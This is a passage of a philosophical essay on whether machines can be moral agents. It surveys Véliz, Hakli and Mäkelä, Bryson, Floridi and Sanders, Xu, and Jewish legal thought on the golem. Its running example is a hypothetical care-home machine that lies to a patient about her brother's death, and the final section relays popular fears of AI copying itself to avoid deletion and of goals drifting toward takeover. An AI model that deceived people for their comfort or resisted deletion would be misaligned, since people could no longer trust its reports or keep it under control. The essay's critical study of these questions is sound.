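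Véliz argues that a moral agent acts for moral reasons, that a reason is something that matters to the agent, and that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. A person would help because she knows how aching arms feel and wants to relieve the shopper's pain. For the robot, Véliz says, the sight of the struggling shopper is only an instruction. She therefore merges two of Moor's grades of ethical machine. Moor thought an explicit ethical agent could act from ethics without consciousness, while Véliz thinks only a full ethical agent could.

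An algorithm without feelings can at best pursue a substitute for what is good. Programmers might, for example, tell it never to make people cry, as a rough way of preventing suffering. But children cry when doctors vaccinate them. The programmers can add an exception, but another unforeseen case will soon come up. The care-home machine is an example. Keeping a patient calm is usually good for her, so calm is a reasonable substitute. But a nurse would have understood why it was the wrong aim on the evening after her brother died.

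Véliz wrote in 2021 that we cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. This no longer describes how chatbots behave, since they often change their answers when users give them reasons, and they decline some requests on moral grounds. But Véliz can reply with another of her examples, in which a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain and does not know what she is complaining about.

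If that is right, no amount of good behaviour could prove that a machine responds to reasons. The disagreement is then about what it means to respond to a reason. Fischer and Ravizza's compatibilist test does not mention feeling. Semler, in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, holds that even moral understanding is possible without consciousness. *Artificial Persons (2026)* likewise argues that a system with no experience could in principle meet the paper's condition for personhood.

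A critic might also point out that people born unable to feel physical pain still know it is wrong to break someone's arm. This does not refute Véliz, who says that we need not have felt every kind of pain to sympathise with it. A man can feel for a woman in labour, and someone who has never felt a burn has still known fear or loneliness.

Wrongs that cause no pain are harder for her to explain. If a man reads his sister's diary and she never finds out, he has wronged her without hurting her. The lie in the care home soothed the woman when she heard it, but it was wrong even before it led to any suffering, because she had asked a question and was entitled to a true answer. It is not obvious that understanding this requires the ability to feel.

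Véliz could answer that a being that cares about nothing will not care about anyone's rights either. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move us to act morally and that we also need feelings. She also points to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and still feel no remorse. But followers of Kant dispute Hume's view of motivation, because they think recognising a duty can be enough to move someone to do it. So Véliz's argument is most persuasive to people who already agree with Hume.

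### Values that someone else installed

Each of these arguments identifies a capacity that machines lack, and a roboticist can always reply that a future machine will have it. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä therefore imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects on its own values and keeps those it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that even this robot may not be responsible for what it does, because of how it came to be that way.

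They rely on Alfred Mele, who invented the case of the goddess and the embryo. In another of his cases, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth, after years of careful thought, has decided that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly remove Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now enjoys her long days in the office, and if she reflects on her new life, she approves of it, as Ann does of hers. Although the two women are now alike in every relevant respect, Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because their histories differ.

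Hakli and Mäkelä argue that engineers do to a robot roughly what the brainwashers did to Beth. They anticipate the objection that people don't choose their values either, since genes and upbringing shape everyone. They answer that it matters how a person's values were formed and whether the person can get rid of them. They describe a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, then grows uneasy about the killing, gives up almost everything his father taught him and becomes a peace activist. They think a robot cannot give up its most basic goals in this way.

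Hakli and Mäkelä also don't think that a robot can become more than a tool by learning. A robot needs a goal before it will learn anything, such as a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour. Engineers supply that first goal, the robot cannot discard it, and it steers everything the robot later learns. They reached the same conclusion again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

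However, they also say that such values need not come from a person, which causes a problem for their view. Evolution gave human babies an aversion to pain and a need for company. Babies don't choose these, and few adults could get rid of either. By Hakli and Mäkelä's standard, these desires are compelled, and much of what people do is rooted in them. If acting on compelled desires removed responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

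They could reply that inborn desires leave a lot open. Hunger alone doesn't determine whether a man steals, because he also has views about theft, which he could have revised. But then a machine with a sufficiently general goal may count as responsible for the same reason. Training a system to be helpful and honest determines much less about any one conversation than brainwashing determined about Beth's working week. And many trained systems use the reward only during training, so it is not clear that the finished system still has it as a goal.

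Beth also differs from the robot in that she had worked out values for herself, and much of what seems wrong in her case is that the dean destroyed them. A new robot has no values to destroy. Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot lose, and he says those values are compelled even though the devil did not override any earlier ones. In a 2025 paper, he still treats it as an open question whether an agent needs a certain kind of history to be responsible, given imaginary agents who have only just come into existence. If responsibility requires such a history, a newly built machine cannot be responsible. If it requires only the absence of manipulation, the answer depends on whether building a mind counts as manipulating it, which the comparison with Beth does not settle.

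### Bryson's case against building responsible machines

Bryson, a computer scientist, thinks we should decide what kind of machine to build based on how it would affect human accountability, and that we should not give machines the role of responsible agent. Her position does not depend on whether any of the arguments above are correct.

Schmitz and Bryson develop this view for government offices. They worry about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost because officials work with a system whose moral status is in dispute. An official who wrongly stops someone's benefits could say that the system decided. They argue that people create these arrangements through their choices about how to build a system and organise the office around it, that using AI never makes them unavoidable, and that anyone who designs an office this way is negligent.

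They would keep responsibility with people because accountability needs someone who responds to penalties. Officials behave well partly because they want promotion and do not want to spend any of their limited lives in prison. Strictly, an office needs only a holder who responds to penalties, not one who can suffer, but in human beings that responsiveness depends on the capacity to suffer. They also propose that every use of AI in government keep clear human lines of accountability and let staff check that the system works correctly. An office should not use AI at all where that would make it less legitimate or less able to look after the public's long-term interests.

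Schmitz and Bryson find the word "tool" too narrow for AI. They compare AI to the rules and procedures of an office, which shape what officials do but have no moral status of their own. Their position still fits the tool view as defined here, because they hold only people responsible for the results.

Véliz has a similar practical worry. She thinks that locking a robot in a cell would only be a show of punishment, and that the people who designed, commissioned and supervised it would meanwhile escape blame. But a machine and its makers could both be at fault, just as one bank robber's guilt does not reduce his partner's. Bryson and Véliz can fairly reply that an organisation only needs an excuse that people will accept, even if it is unsound.

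A more serious problem is that Bryson's argument concerns what we should do, so it cannot establish what a machine is. Suppose a company ignores her advice and builds the robot that Hakli and Mäkelä imagine, with emotions and considered values. If that robot does something cruel, the fact that nobody should have built it doesn't settle whether it is a moral agent, and calling it a tool may be useful but false.

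Her rule that staff must be able to check a system also seems hard to follow when even experts cannot say which patterns it uses. Schmitz and Bryson reply that people who call AI necessarily opaque ignore a large body of research and established standards on transparency. By their rules, an office that cannot check a system should not use it. This is a good answer for anyone deciding what to buy, but it doesn't fully deal with harm that careful people could not have foreseen, where there may be a responsibility gap.

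### The care-home machine without the soul

All of these philosophers would tell the woman's family to blame people, not the machine, but for different reasons. Johnson would say the lie was part of what the manufacturer and the home did together when they made the machine and put it beside a patient who would ask about her brother. They did not intend the lie, but they took a risk with her. Véliz would add that the machine had only a stand-in for the woman's good and could not know what it means to miss a brother's funeral. For Himma, anger at the machine makes no sense if it cannot feel shame.

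Hakli and Mäkelä could accept that the machine believed the brother was dead, intended to deceive her and even felt sorry for her, and still hold that it was not responsible, because its makers gave it the priority it acted on. Aquinas would deny even that the machine lied, because it had nothing in mind that its words could contradict.

Bryson would ask who at the home was in charge of what the machine told patients about their families. If nobody was, the managers are at fault for not assigning anyone, even if they could not have predicted this lie. She would want a named member of staff to be responsible, with records of what the machine says and the power to stop it. The family could use this advice without deciding whether the machine has a mind.

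The philosophers would disagree about a later model that really felt remorse. Himma and Véliz would have to reconsider, since their main reason for excusing the machine would no longer apply. Hakli and Mäkelä would still ask where its values came from, and Bryson would question the decision to build it.

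## The view that a machine is neither a person nor a mere tool

Some thinkers hold that a machine can act but cannot sin or deserve punishment. They agree with the tool view that a machine cannot be guilty, but they deny that everything a machine does is really done by the people behind it. Animals are the familiar example of beings that act but cannot sin. Jewish law has long discussed a stranger example, the golem, a human-shaped creature that a person makes and that most authorities think has no human soul.

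### Rava's man

The legal debate draws on a short story in the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), a collection of Jewish law and legend. Rava, a fourth-century teacher, says that righteous people could create a world if they wished. He creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man and gets no answer, so he concludes that other scholars made the man and tells him to return to his dust. The Talmud then mentions two rabbis who studied the *Book of Creation* every Sabbath eve, created a calf and ate it.

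Rava's man seems to have understood and followed Rava's directions, as Daniel Nevins (2019) points out in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*. But the man did not speak, and Jewish commentators took speech as a mark of the human soul, the *neshama*. Nachmanides wrote in the thirteenth century that this soul is what enables people to understand, speak and do everything else they do. Samuel Eidels, a Polish commentator known as the Maharsha (1555–1631), inferred from the man's silence that Rava had been unable to give him such a soul. Judah Loew of Prague, an older contemporary of Eidels, likewise wrote that Rava lacked the power to bring a speaking soul into a man.

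Silence alone is weak evidence that someone lacks a soul, since people who cannot speak have souls too. Mois Navon (2025), in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, notes that killing a mute person is murder, so Zeira must have had other evidence. Navon suggests that Zeira may have had a supernatural ability to tell whether the man had even the potential to speak. Alternatively, Zeira may have already known that his friends had conjured the man, and spoke to him only to make sure. In that case he took little risk, because the words "return to your dust" would have done nothing to a real human being.

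### Hakham Tzvi's questions

Tzvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718), a rabbi known as Hakham Tzvi, asked whether a golem could count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten that Jewish law requires for certain prayers. According to a family tradition, his grandfather had made one. One argument for counting a golem was that it might be Jewish. The Talmud teaches that the Torah regards anyone who raises an orphan at home as the child's parent, and a golem's maker has at least as good a claim to be its parent.

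Hakham Tzvi decided that a golem could not complete a quorum because Zeira had destroyed one. He reasoned that a pious man would not have destroyed a creature that could serve this purpose.

That argument leaves Zeira open to a charge of murder. Hakham Tzvi cleared him through a close reading of Genesis 9:6, which forbids shedding human blood. The Hebrew can mean "man within man", which he took to cover only those who formed inside a human mother. Rava's man had no mother, so destroying him did not count as shedding human blood under the verse.

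Hakham Tzvi's rule does not depend on what the golem can think or do. By the same reasoning, destroying a machine could never be murder, however intelligent the machine became. Navon considers the rule an anomaly. In his account, a being's status in Jewish thought generally depends on whether it has a human soul, and Zeira was innocent because Rava's man had none. He cites a present-day authority, Asher Weiss, who says that how a being came into existence is irrelevant to its status. Another, J. David Bleich, conjectures that Hakham Tzvi had in mind only creatures without reason. If Bleich is right, the rule and the soul test agree about every golem anyone had described, and Hakham Tzvi never ruled on a golem that could reason.

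### A being that owes no commandments

Both questions are about how people may treat a golem. The rest of Jewish law suggests an answer to whether a golem can do wrong. To sin is to break a commandment, and only someone bound by the commandments can break one. Under Jewish law, even non-Jews must obey seven laws, including bans on murder and theft. If no commandment binds a golem, then it cannot sin, just as an animal cannot. Hakham Tzvi's son, Jacob Emden, compared a golem to an animal in human form.

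Some human beings are in a position partly similar to the golem's. The Mishnah, the law code at the core of the Talmud, says that it is bad luck to collide with a child, an insane person or a deaf-mute, whom the rabbis assumed to lack understanding. Anyone who injures them must pay, but they pay nothing if they injure someone else. They are moral patients without being responsible for what they do. The golem is not responsible either, and it also lacks their protection, at least against being killed, even though it can act, for example by carrying a message or breaking a window.

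The Talmud's rules about messengers bear on who is responsible if someone sends a golem to steal. Under the usual rule, a messenger sent to do wrong is guilty, because he should have obeyed God rather than the sender. Two rabbis in the tractate Bava Metzia limit this rule. Ravina applies it only to messengers bound by the commandments, and Rav Sama only to messengers who can choose whether to do the deed. They were discussing a courtyard that takes in stolen goods for its owner. Both held the owner liable, because a courtyard is not bound by the commandments and cannot choose.

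Ravina's and Rav Sama's reasons could lead to different verdicts for a golem or a machine. Suppose a machine grants some requests and refuses others, and a thief has it empty someone's bank account. On Ravina's reasoning, the thief is guilty of the theft because the machine isn't bound by the commandments. On Rav Sama's, the thief might escape guilt if the machine's ability to refuse amounts to a choice. Ravina's reasoning seems better suited to machines, because it doesn't let people escape guilt by building a machine that can refuse. Even so, it is little help in the case of the family in the care home, because nobody sent the machine to lie.

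### How Nevins and Navon apply this to AI

Nevins wrote his opinion for the law committee of Conservative Judaism, which approved it 18–0 in June 2019. The questions before him included whether Jews are liable when a machine works for them on the Sabbath, and whether a robot could perform a commandment or be treated as a person, or even as a Jew. He describes a change in our relationship to machines, from mere tools to possible ethical agents. He sees the task as assigning responsibility for what machines do on people's behalf, as distinct from what people do with machines.

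Nevins borrows a scale similar to Moor's from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write about machine ethics. It runs from "operational morality", which covers much the same machines as Moor's implicit ethical agents, to full moral agency. In between is "functional morality", the ability to assess some of the morally significant aspects of one's own actions. An autopilot is highly independent but insensitive to ethics, while a program that advises doctors on doses has little independence. Nevins worries most about machines that are both highly independent and highly sensitive to ethics.

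Nevins says that artificial agents, like the golem, are not party to the Torah's covenant and so are not bound by its commandments. But he is more concerned with stopping people from using machines to evade their own obligations, and his example is the Sabbath. An observant Jew may not turn up the heating that day, but many would accept it if he remarked that he was cold and a non-Jewish friend adjusted the thermostat. A voice-controlled thermostat would respond to the same remark. If that is allowed, he could soon be ordering meals, cars and deliveries without technically doing any work, and the day of rest would lose its purpose. Nevins would permit such commands only for a positive religious reason, such as caring for people's comfort and dignity.

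Nevins worries more about harm to other people. He quotes the Orthodox rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein (1933–2015), who feared that a clever thief could commit a perfect crime by using a mechanism too indirect for the traditional rules on damage to cover. Lichtenstein asked whether the delay between act and result, and the independence of an advanced system, would free people from responsibility for what they had done. He called on the leading rabbis to close this gap in the law. Nevins suggests that Jewish law might be lenient about ritual, which is between people and God, and stricter about anything that can damage others. So someone who puts machines in a category of their own can be as strict about human responsibility as any defender of the tool view.

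Navon calls today's machines "mindless" but thinks future ones may have human-level consciousness, which he treats as the modern name for the *neshama*. He considers moral intelligence, the ability to tell good from evil, the mark of such a soul, and holds that it doesn't require a human body. Today's machines therefore have roughly the status of Rava's man, except that they can talk, so a chatbot would pass Zeira's test. Navon concedes that conversation can no longer show that a machine is conscious, and that many people think no conclusive test exists.

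He does not conclude that we may treat machines however we like. The Bible requires compassion for animals, and some rabbis explain this by cruelty's effect on the cruel person. It also forbids priests to climb to the altar by steps, so that they do not expose their nakedness to the stones. Jewish commentators reasoned that if we must not shame stones, which cannot mind, we must certainly not shame people. Someone who insults the care-home machine could therefore be practising a vice even if the insult wrongs nobody.

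Navon adds a rule from Jewish law that doubt about a biblical commandment calls for the stricter course. If there were reasonable doubt about whether a machine had human-level consciousness, we would therefore have to treat it as a full person. Navon thus counts a machine as a golem only while no such doubt exists. The rule would certainly protect the machine from destruction. It is much less clear that the rule would let us punish the machine, because a cautious court also avoids punishing a being that may be innocent.

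### When a program counts as an agent

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, then both at Oxford, reached a neutral category without theology, starting from the classification of evil. Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, which humans cause, such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders argued that independent software causes harms that fit neither class well, because nature didn't produce them and yet no human may have chosen them.

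In 2004 they followed this with a theory of the agents involved, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. It depends on what they call a level of abstraction, which is a choice of what to observe about a thing. A buyer who looks at a used car asks how many owners it has had. A mechanic asks about the engine, and an insurer about the price of spare parts. Each of them describes the same car correctly, using different observations. Floridi and Sanders say that we can only decide whether something is an agent once we have said which observations we are using. At the right level, an agent meets three conditions:

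1. It is interactive, which means that it and its surroundings can act on each other.
2. It is autonomous, which means that it can change its own state without something outside prompting the change.
3. It is adaptable, which means that its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

They illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator opens the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. If it draws or wins, the operator adds more beads of the same colours. After enough games, Menace never loses.

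Someone who watches Menace play one game sees that it is interactive and autonomous but has no evidence that it adapts. Someone who watches a tournament sees it improve, so at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes finds that the apparent learning is only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at this level Menace is not an agent.

The care-home machine would count as an agent from a nurse's point of view. It answers patients, reminds them about their medicine without being asked, and may gradually learn which phrases calm each patient. A technician with access to the code might see only a program that follows its rules. This difference worries other computer ethicists. According to *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, if a fixed table controls a program and we look at it from the designer's level, it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully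 responsible for what it does.

Floridi and Sanders can answer that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others, and that users of commercial software rarely see its code. But it is odd to decide whether a machine is an agent by who may look inside it. It is odder still for modern systems, whose developers can read every number that training produced and often cannot say why the machine chose a particular sentence. By the reasoning about Menace, access to those numbers would remove the machine's agency, although seeing them would not have helped anyone predict the lie.

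### The threshold test

Floridi and Sanders defend their broad use of "moral agent" for any source of good or evil by imagining two agents, H and W, in a hospital. Both monitor patients, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is a human and the other is a program, but we cannot tell which from what we have observed. If we are willing to call the human's act good or evil based on these observations, they argue, we should say the same of the program's.

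They use a threshold to decide whether an agent is morally good or evil. We choose what to observe and a function that turns the observations at a given time into a single number. Then we agree on a tolerance, the highest value we will accept. The agent is morally good as long as the number never exceeds the tolerance, and morally evil if any of its actions pushes the number above it. For a hospital thermostat that responds to patients' health, the number could be the difference between how well the patients are and how well they ought to be. For a spam filter, it could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly.

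In the care home, the result depends heavily on the choice of function. Suppose the home scores each patient's distress from 0 to 10 and sets the tolerance at 4. On the evening of the lie, the woman's score is 2, and the truth would have raised it to 9. By this measure, the machine counts as good, and it would have counted as evil if it had told her the truth. Two weeks later, the visitor accidentally reveals the truth and her score passes 4. The machine now counts as evil, even though it may have said nothing to her that day.

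Suppose instead that the home treats the machine like a spam filter and tolerates false answers up to 1 per cent. The machine gives 200 answers a day, or 2,800 in two weeks. The woman asks about her brother every evening and gets 14 false replies, which is half of 1 per cent, so the machine is good again. But if the home counts false statements about a relative's death and tolerates none, the machine is evil from the first evening.

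The lie counts as wrong in itself only under the third measure, and the test gives the home no reason to choose that measure. Floridi and Sanders accept that people must set the tolerance by ethical judgement. The theologian Ximian Xu, in *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), accuses them of computerising morality, as if one could model right and wrong like a physical system. This criticism seems fair if the test is meant to discover what is right. It is less damaging if the test only records a standard that people have already argued for, because the home would then have had to decide in advance whether calm mattered more than truth. The home could also have applied the same standard to its nurses.

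The test produces a verdict on conduct. Floridi and Sanders call the source of a good or evil act "accountable" for it, and reserve "responsible" for an agent that also has the right mental states and so deserves praise or blame. They think it would be ridiculous to scold a program. Their human example is Oedipus, who did everything he could to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother but did both anyway. He was the source of the evil but was not to blame for it. Their "moral agent" therefore only has to be accountable for good or evil, which is what the neutral category requires.

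### Wolves, dogs and condemned oxen

People often use the phrase "machines are morally neutral" to make two different claims. The first is that good and evil do not apply to machines, just as they do not apply to animals. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, says that knowing good and evil sets human beings apart from cattle and beasts. A wolf that kills a lamb harms the lamb and the shepherd, as a drought would, but it does nothing wrong, because no rule forbids it to kill.

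The second claim is that a machine's actions can be good or evil, but the machine cannot be blamed for them. Similarly, a man who hits a nurse because of a delusion that she is poisoning him does something wrong, but his illness excuses him. Floridi and Sanders make a claim of this kind about both machines and animals. They describe search-and-rescue dogs as sources of morally good action, although the dogs think they are playing a game.

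The difference matters to the woman in the care home, and may matter a great deal to her family. Suppose an inquiry finds that the manufacturer and the home took every reasonable precaution. The first claim then implies that she suffered a misfortune but nobody wronged her. The second implies that the machine wronged her by telling her a lie it ought not to have told, even if nobody deserves blame.

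Jewish law mostly supports the first claim. If a golem owes no commandments, it has no standard to fall short of. The treatment of animals is more complicated. The Bible orders the stoning of an ox that kills a person, and the Mishnah requires a court of 23 judges to hear the case, as it does for a human on a capital charge. Nevins reports that Rabbi Eliezer wanted people to kill a dangerous wolf or lion on the spot, but Rabbi Akiva insisted on the court, and the law followed Akiva.

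The judges who condemn the ox are not punishing it for wickedness, as the Mishnah explains in a related case. The Bible also condemns an animal with which a person has had sex. The Mishnah asks how the animal has sinned, and answers that it dies because a human being came to disaster through it. The judges also distinguish between what an ox does and what people make it do. An ox that kills someone in the arena is not put to death, because the Bible speaks of an ox that gores, not one that people have goaded into goring.

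Machines may fit the second claim better than wolves do. A wolf cannot consult a rule against killing lambs, but a chatbot can state the rule against lying, apply it to new cases and usually keep it. When it lies, we can say that it broke a rule it otherwise follows. But a clock that runs slow also falls short of a standard, and nobody thinks the clock has done wrong, because the standard belongs to the people who want to know the time. On Floridi and Sanders's test, a spam filter that loses too many messages is evil, though most of us would just call it broken. Anyone who wants to say that a machine acted wrongly, and not only that it fell short of its users' standard, probably has to require something like functional morality, so that the machine can at least assess what it is doing. Véliz and her critics disagree about whether a system that feels nothing can do that.

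Philip Brey (2014) calls artefacts "moral factors" rather than agents, meaning that they belong to a network of people and things and affect its moral outcomes. He expects that some future robots may deliberate about moral questions and so resemble human moral agents, but thinks they will probably still lack important features of a full agent. His account is compatible with everything in the first claim and still treats machines as morally significant, but it gives the woman's family no grounds for saying that the machine wronged her.

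The comparison with animals also has limits. The philosopher John Sullins raised the possibility, without fully endorsing it, that a robot might share responsibility as a working dog does. Audrey Balogh (2019) accepts that the dog can be one point of responsibility in a network of agents but denies that the robot can. People have used both for their own purposes, but a dog has dispositions before anyone trains it, while people engineer a robot's behaviour from the start.

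A dog and a trained machine are less different than they seem, since breeders have shaped dogs for thousands of years and developers did not design many of their systems' habits. Still, a dog has purposes unrelated to its handler, such as finding food and company, while it is hard to name any purpose of the care-home machine that did not come from its training. That is some reason to call the dog's acts its own and to hesitate about the machine's.

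### Xu's derived agency

Xu accepts that hesitation and builds a Christian theory on it. He works in the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that goes back to Calvin, and uses its distinction between an archetype, the ultimate pattern, and an ectype, a copy or reflection of it. Reformed theologians have long used this distinction to say that human knowledge of God reflects, in a limited way, God's knowledge of himself. Xu applies it to action. On his account, humans are made in God's image and in turn make machines partly in their own, so a machine has partial moral agency, which derives from human agency and extends it.

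Xu reaches this position through the work of Deborah Johnson, who defends the tool view but denies that computers are morally neutral. She and Keith Miller compare a person who opens a door for someone carrying a heavy package with an electric eye that does the same. Although the function is identical, they argue that the person's act has a social meaning, while the electric eye has only mechanical operations. Xu replies that we can still see those operations as an extension of a human practice. Johnson also says that computers are tethered to the people who make and use them, but Xu objects that she never explains what kind of tie this is. He answers that it is the tie of a copy to its original.

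Xu's practical interest is in robots that help with pastoral care, the work of comforting and supporting members of a church. Such a robot could take part in caring for people, but the human carer would keep a unique role and remain responsible. On this view, the care-home machine's evening conversations reflected the attention a nurse would give, and its lie distorted that care. The nurse and her employers would still be responsible for the lie.

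Xu's account explains where a machine's agency would come from, but does not clearly show that the machine has any. A portrait is derived from a face but cannot see. Xu needs a reason to think that some moral agency passes from humans to the machine. The electric eye example does not give one, because a doorstop also extends the human practice of holding doors and has no moral agency.

Xu's parallel with creation raises a further problem. In Christian teaching, people derive everything they are from God, yet they, not God, are guilty when they sin. If machines related to us exactly as we relate to God, the machine would be guilty of the lie and its makers innocent, the opposite of Xu's conclusion. Xu could reply that a copy is always less than its original, and that engineers cannot pass on the real freedom God gave human beings, so responsibility stops with the last being that is free. This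 is a good reply, but it depends on human freedom and hardly at all on the relation between copy and original, so that someone who holds the tool view could say the same about a hammer.

### Is accountability only another word for repair?

Critics suspect that the neutral category is empty. Floridi and Sanders propose three ways to censure a machine that behaves badly. People can monitor and modify it, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without keeping a copy. They compare these with social disapproval, isolation and capital punishment. But technicians do the same three things to any faulty program, and antivirus software does them automatically. Himma, who thinks accountability makes sense only for conscious beings, could say that calling the machine "accountable" adds nothing here. Floridi and Sanders almost invite this objection when they say that re-engineering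 a machine is no more a punishment than raising the banks of a river to prevent a flood. We don't hold the river accountable, so it is unclear why we should hold the machine accountable.

They reply that we often need to judge conduct before we can judge blame, and sometimes when we cannot judge blame at all. Good parents tell a two-year-old that it was wrong to bite her brother, long before she can be held responsible for it. The example does not fully apply to a machine such as a spam filter, because the parents are helping the child become responsible, and nobody expects a spam filter to become responsible.

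A better reply is that someone must make a moral judgement before they can decide what counts as repairing the machine, whereas engineers who raise a river's banks need to know only where the water went and how high it rose. A technician who knew only that the woman in the care home fell ill might give the machine a more soothing voice, or have it warn visitors not to mention her brother. Either change might prevent another illness, but the second would make the deception worse. Only someone who judges that the machine should not have lied would change what it does when a patient asks about a death.

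People and machines can be judged by the same standard. Floridi and Sanders point out that the world chess federation rates human and computer players by the same system. They also think most of the ethical code for computing professionals, including its rule about honesty, could apply to programs. A care home could check the conduct of nurses and machines against one rule about telling patients of a death, even though only the nurses could be ashamed of breaking it.

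None of this makes the machine accountable in the ordinary sense, which implies answering to someone and having something to lose. A machine may be able to report how it reached a decision, and Nevins mentions campaigns to require this, but a machine that feels nothing loses nothing if its report is unsatisfactory. The critics are right to object to the word "accountable", but they have not refuted the more modest claim that a machine's conduct can be right or wrong by a moral standard, and that it is worth establishing which it is even when blame is inappropriate.

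Bryson and Véliz worry that companies will use any such category as an excuse. Floridi and Sanders count it as an advantage of their view that we can stop searching for a guilty human when the source of an evil was a machine, and manufacturers could use that argument in their own defence. But Floridi and Sanders also hold the creators of artificial agents responsible for what they bring into the world, and we can hold a machine accountable without excusing its makers. The biblical law about the ox condemns an animal that has killed someone, and also holds the owner liable if he had been warned that it was in the habit of goring. The woman's family could likewise ask whether the home had been warned about its machine, and whether the machine had ever told a comforting lie before.

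## The view that free will without a soul is dangerous

Defenders of the tool view and of the neutral category mostly assume that a machine will not choose freely. Other people worry about what would happen if it did. They suspect that a machine able to choose, with no soul to hold it back, would be worse than any tool. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A machine might come to choose its own ends.
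2. What keeps free beings from evil is conscience, guilt, and the love or fear of God.
3. These belong to the soul.
4. The machine has no soul.
5. So it would have the power to do evil and no inner reason to refrain.

People who argue this way usually use "soul" to mean the part of a person that loves, feels guilt and answers to God. The word here doesn't refer to Aquinas's form of a living body or Descartes's thinking substance.

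People who hold this view seldom say what kind of free will they mean. On Fischer and Ravizza's compatibilist account, a responsible agent can recognise moral reasons, so a machine that was free in their sense would already have some inner reason to refrain from harm. The argument therefore works only if "free will" means libertarian free will, or something less than freedom, such as a machine's pursuit of goals nobody gave it.

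The argument is most persuasive when we think about how little of our safety depends on punishment. A nurse working alone at night in a care home could steal from the patients and might get away with it, but most nurses would be ashamed even to consider it. Now suppose a machine works the same shift, knows what money can buy, wants something that costs money, and would feel nothing if it robbed a dying man. The home can install cameras, but it can no longer rely on shame to protect the patients' belongings when nobody is watching.

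### Who holds the view

This is mostly a popular view, with few careful defenders. Even the writers closest to it accept only part of the argument.

*Will AI See Humanity as Termites?* (Stevens, 2025) summarises for Christian readers *Soulless Intelligence* (2024), a book by the engineers Bryan and Greg Trilli. The Trillis use Aquinas's distinction between vegetative, sensitive and rational souls, and say that a robot can imitate all three by refuelling itself, using cameras and writing essays. But they think a robot assigns no special value to human beings unless someone designs it to. A system told to maximise human flourishing might decide to eliminate some humans. They warn that machines far cleverer than we are may make decisions about our lives with "no more 'respect' for us than we have for termites".

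The Trillis reject the first step of this argument. They hold that AI has no free will, and that its lack of a soul is what prevents it from waking up and taking over the world. They think the real danger comes from people who believe and obey AI.

The British academic Eve Poole comes closest to a careful defence of this view in *Robot Souls*. She argues that engineers left untidy human traits, including emotion, intuition and the search for meaning, out of AI because they expected robots to work better without them. She calls these traits "junk code", traces them to the "source code of soul", and credits them with the mutual altruism that keeps humanity alive. According to Singularity Weblog's *Robot Souls & Junk Code*, which introduces an interview with her, she thinks freedom needs these traits because beings who choose freely without knowing everything can make disastrous choices, and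 so need emotions, intuitions, conscience and stories to survive as a species. She thinks that engineers, by copying only our IQ, have made something like a race of "high-functioning psychopaths".

This supports the second step better than an appeal to piety does, because it explains what the restraints are for. But Poole doesn't accept the rest of the argument as it stands. Her publisher, Taylor & Francis, lists free will among the traits that engineers left out, so she doesn't present today's AI as a free machine. She also thinks engineers could add the missing traits. Mind Matters' *All We Need To Do To Give a Robot a Soul Is…* (2023) mocks that hope by ending its headline with "Error 404", the error message for a missing web page.

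In The Jewish Chronicle, the London rabbi Dr Freedman makes a similar argument without mentioning the soul. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that experts thought was a mistake until AlphaGo won. Freedman expects that a general artificial mind could make moral choices just as hard to predict. Parents teach morality by asking a child, "How would you like it if someone called you names?", but he doubts that this could work on a machine. He also thinks moral choice requires love and empathy, which only someone unique, irreplaceable and vulnerable to loss can have, whereas engineers could mass-produce an artificial mind. This last point is open to doubt, because a machine with a thousand copies might still lose a person it was attached to, who could not be copied.

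### Golems that got out of control

Popular writers often support the argument with golem stories. One of the oldest concerns Elijah of Chełm, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi and an ancestor of Hakham Tzvi. In a version a Christian author recorded in 1674, Elijah made a golem for housework and put the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", on its forehead. The golem kept growing. When Elijah could no longer reach its forehead, he told it to take off its boots, and as it bent down he rubbed out the first letter, which left *met*, "dead". The golem turned back into clay, fell on him and crushed him. Hakham Tzvi told his son a milder version, in which Elijah feared that the golem would destroy the world but escaped with a scarred face.

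The Prague story is better known, and the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* retells it. Judah Loew made a golem to protect the Jews from attack and put it to rest before every Sabbath. One Friday he forgot, and the golem grew and rampaged in a rage until Loew ran out of the synagogue and tore the name of God from its mouth.

*AI and the Golem* (2025), published on the Jewish educational website Aish, matches such stories to fears about AI. The golem that keeps growing is like a system that copies itself to avoid deletion. The violent golem is like a system whose goals drift from ours. The golem that follows orders too literally is like an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and tries to turn the whole planet into them. The writer concludes that power without conscience cannot last. One reader went further, commenting that these machines are "ungodly therefore very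 dangerous".

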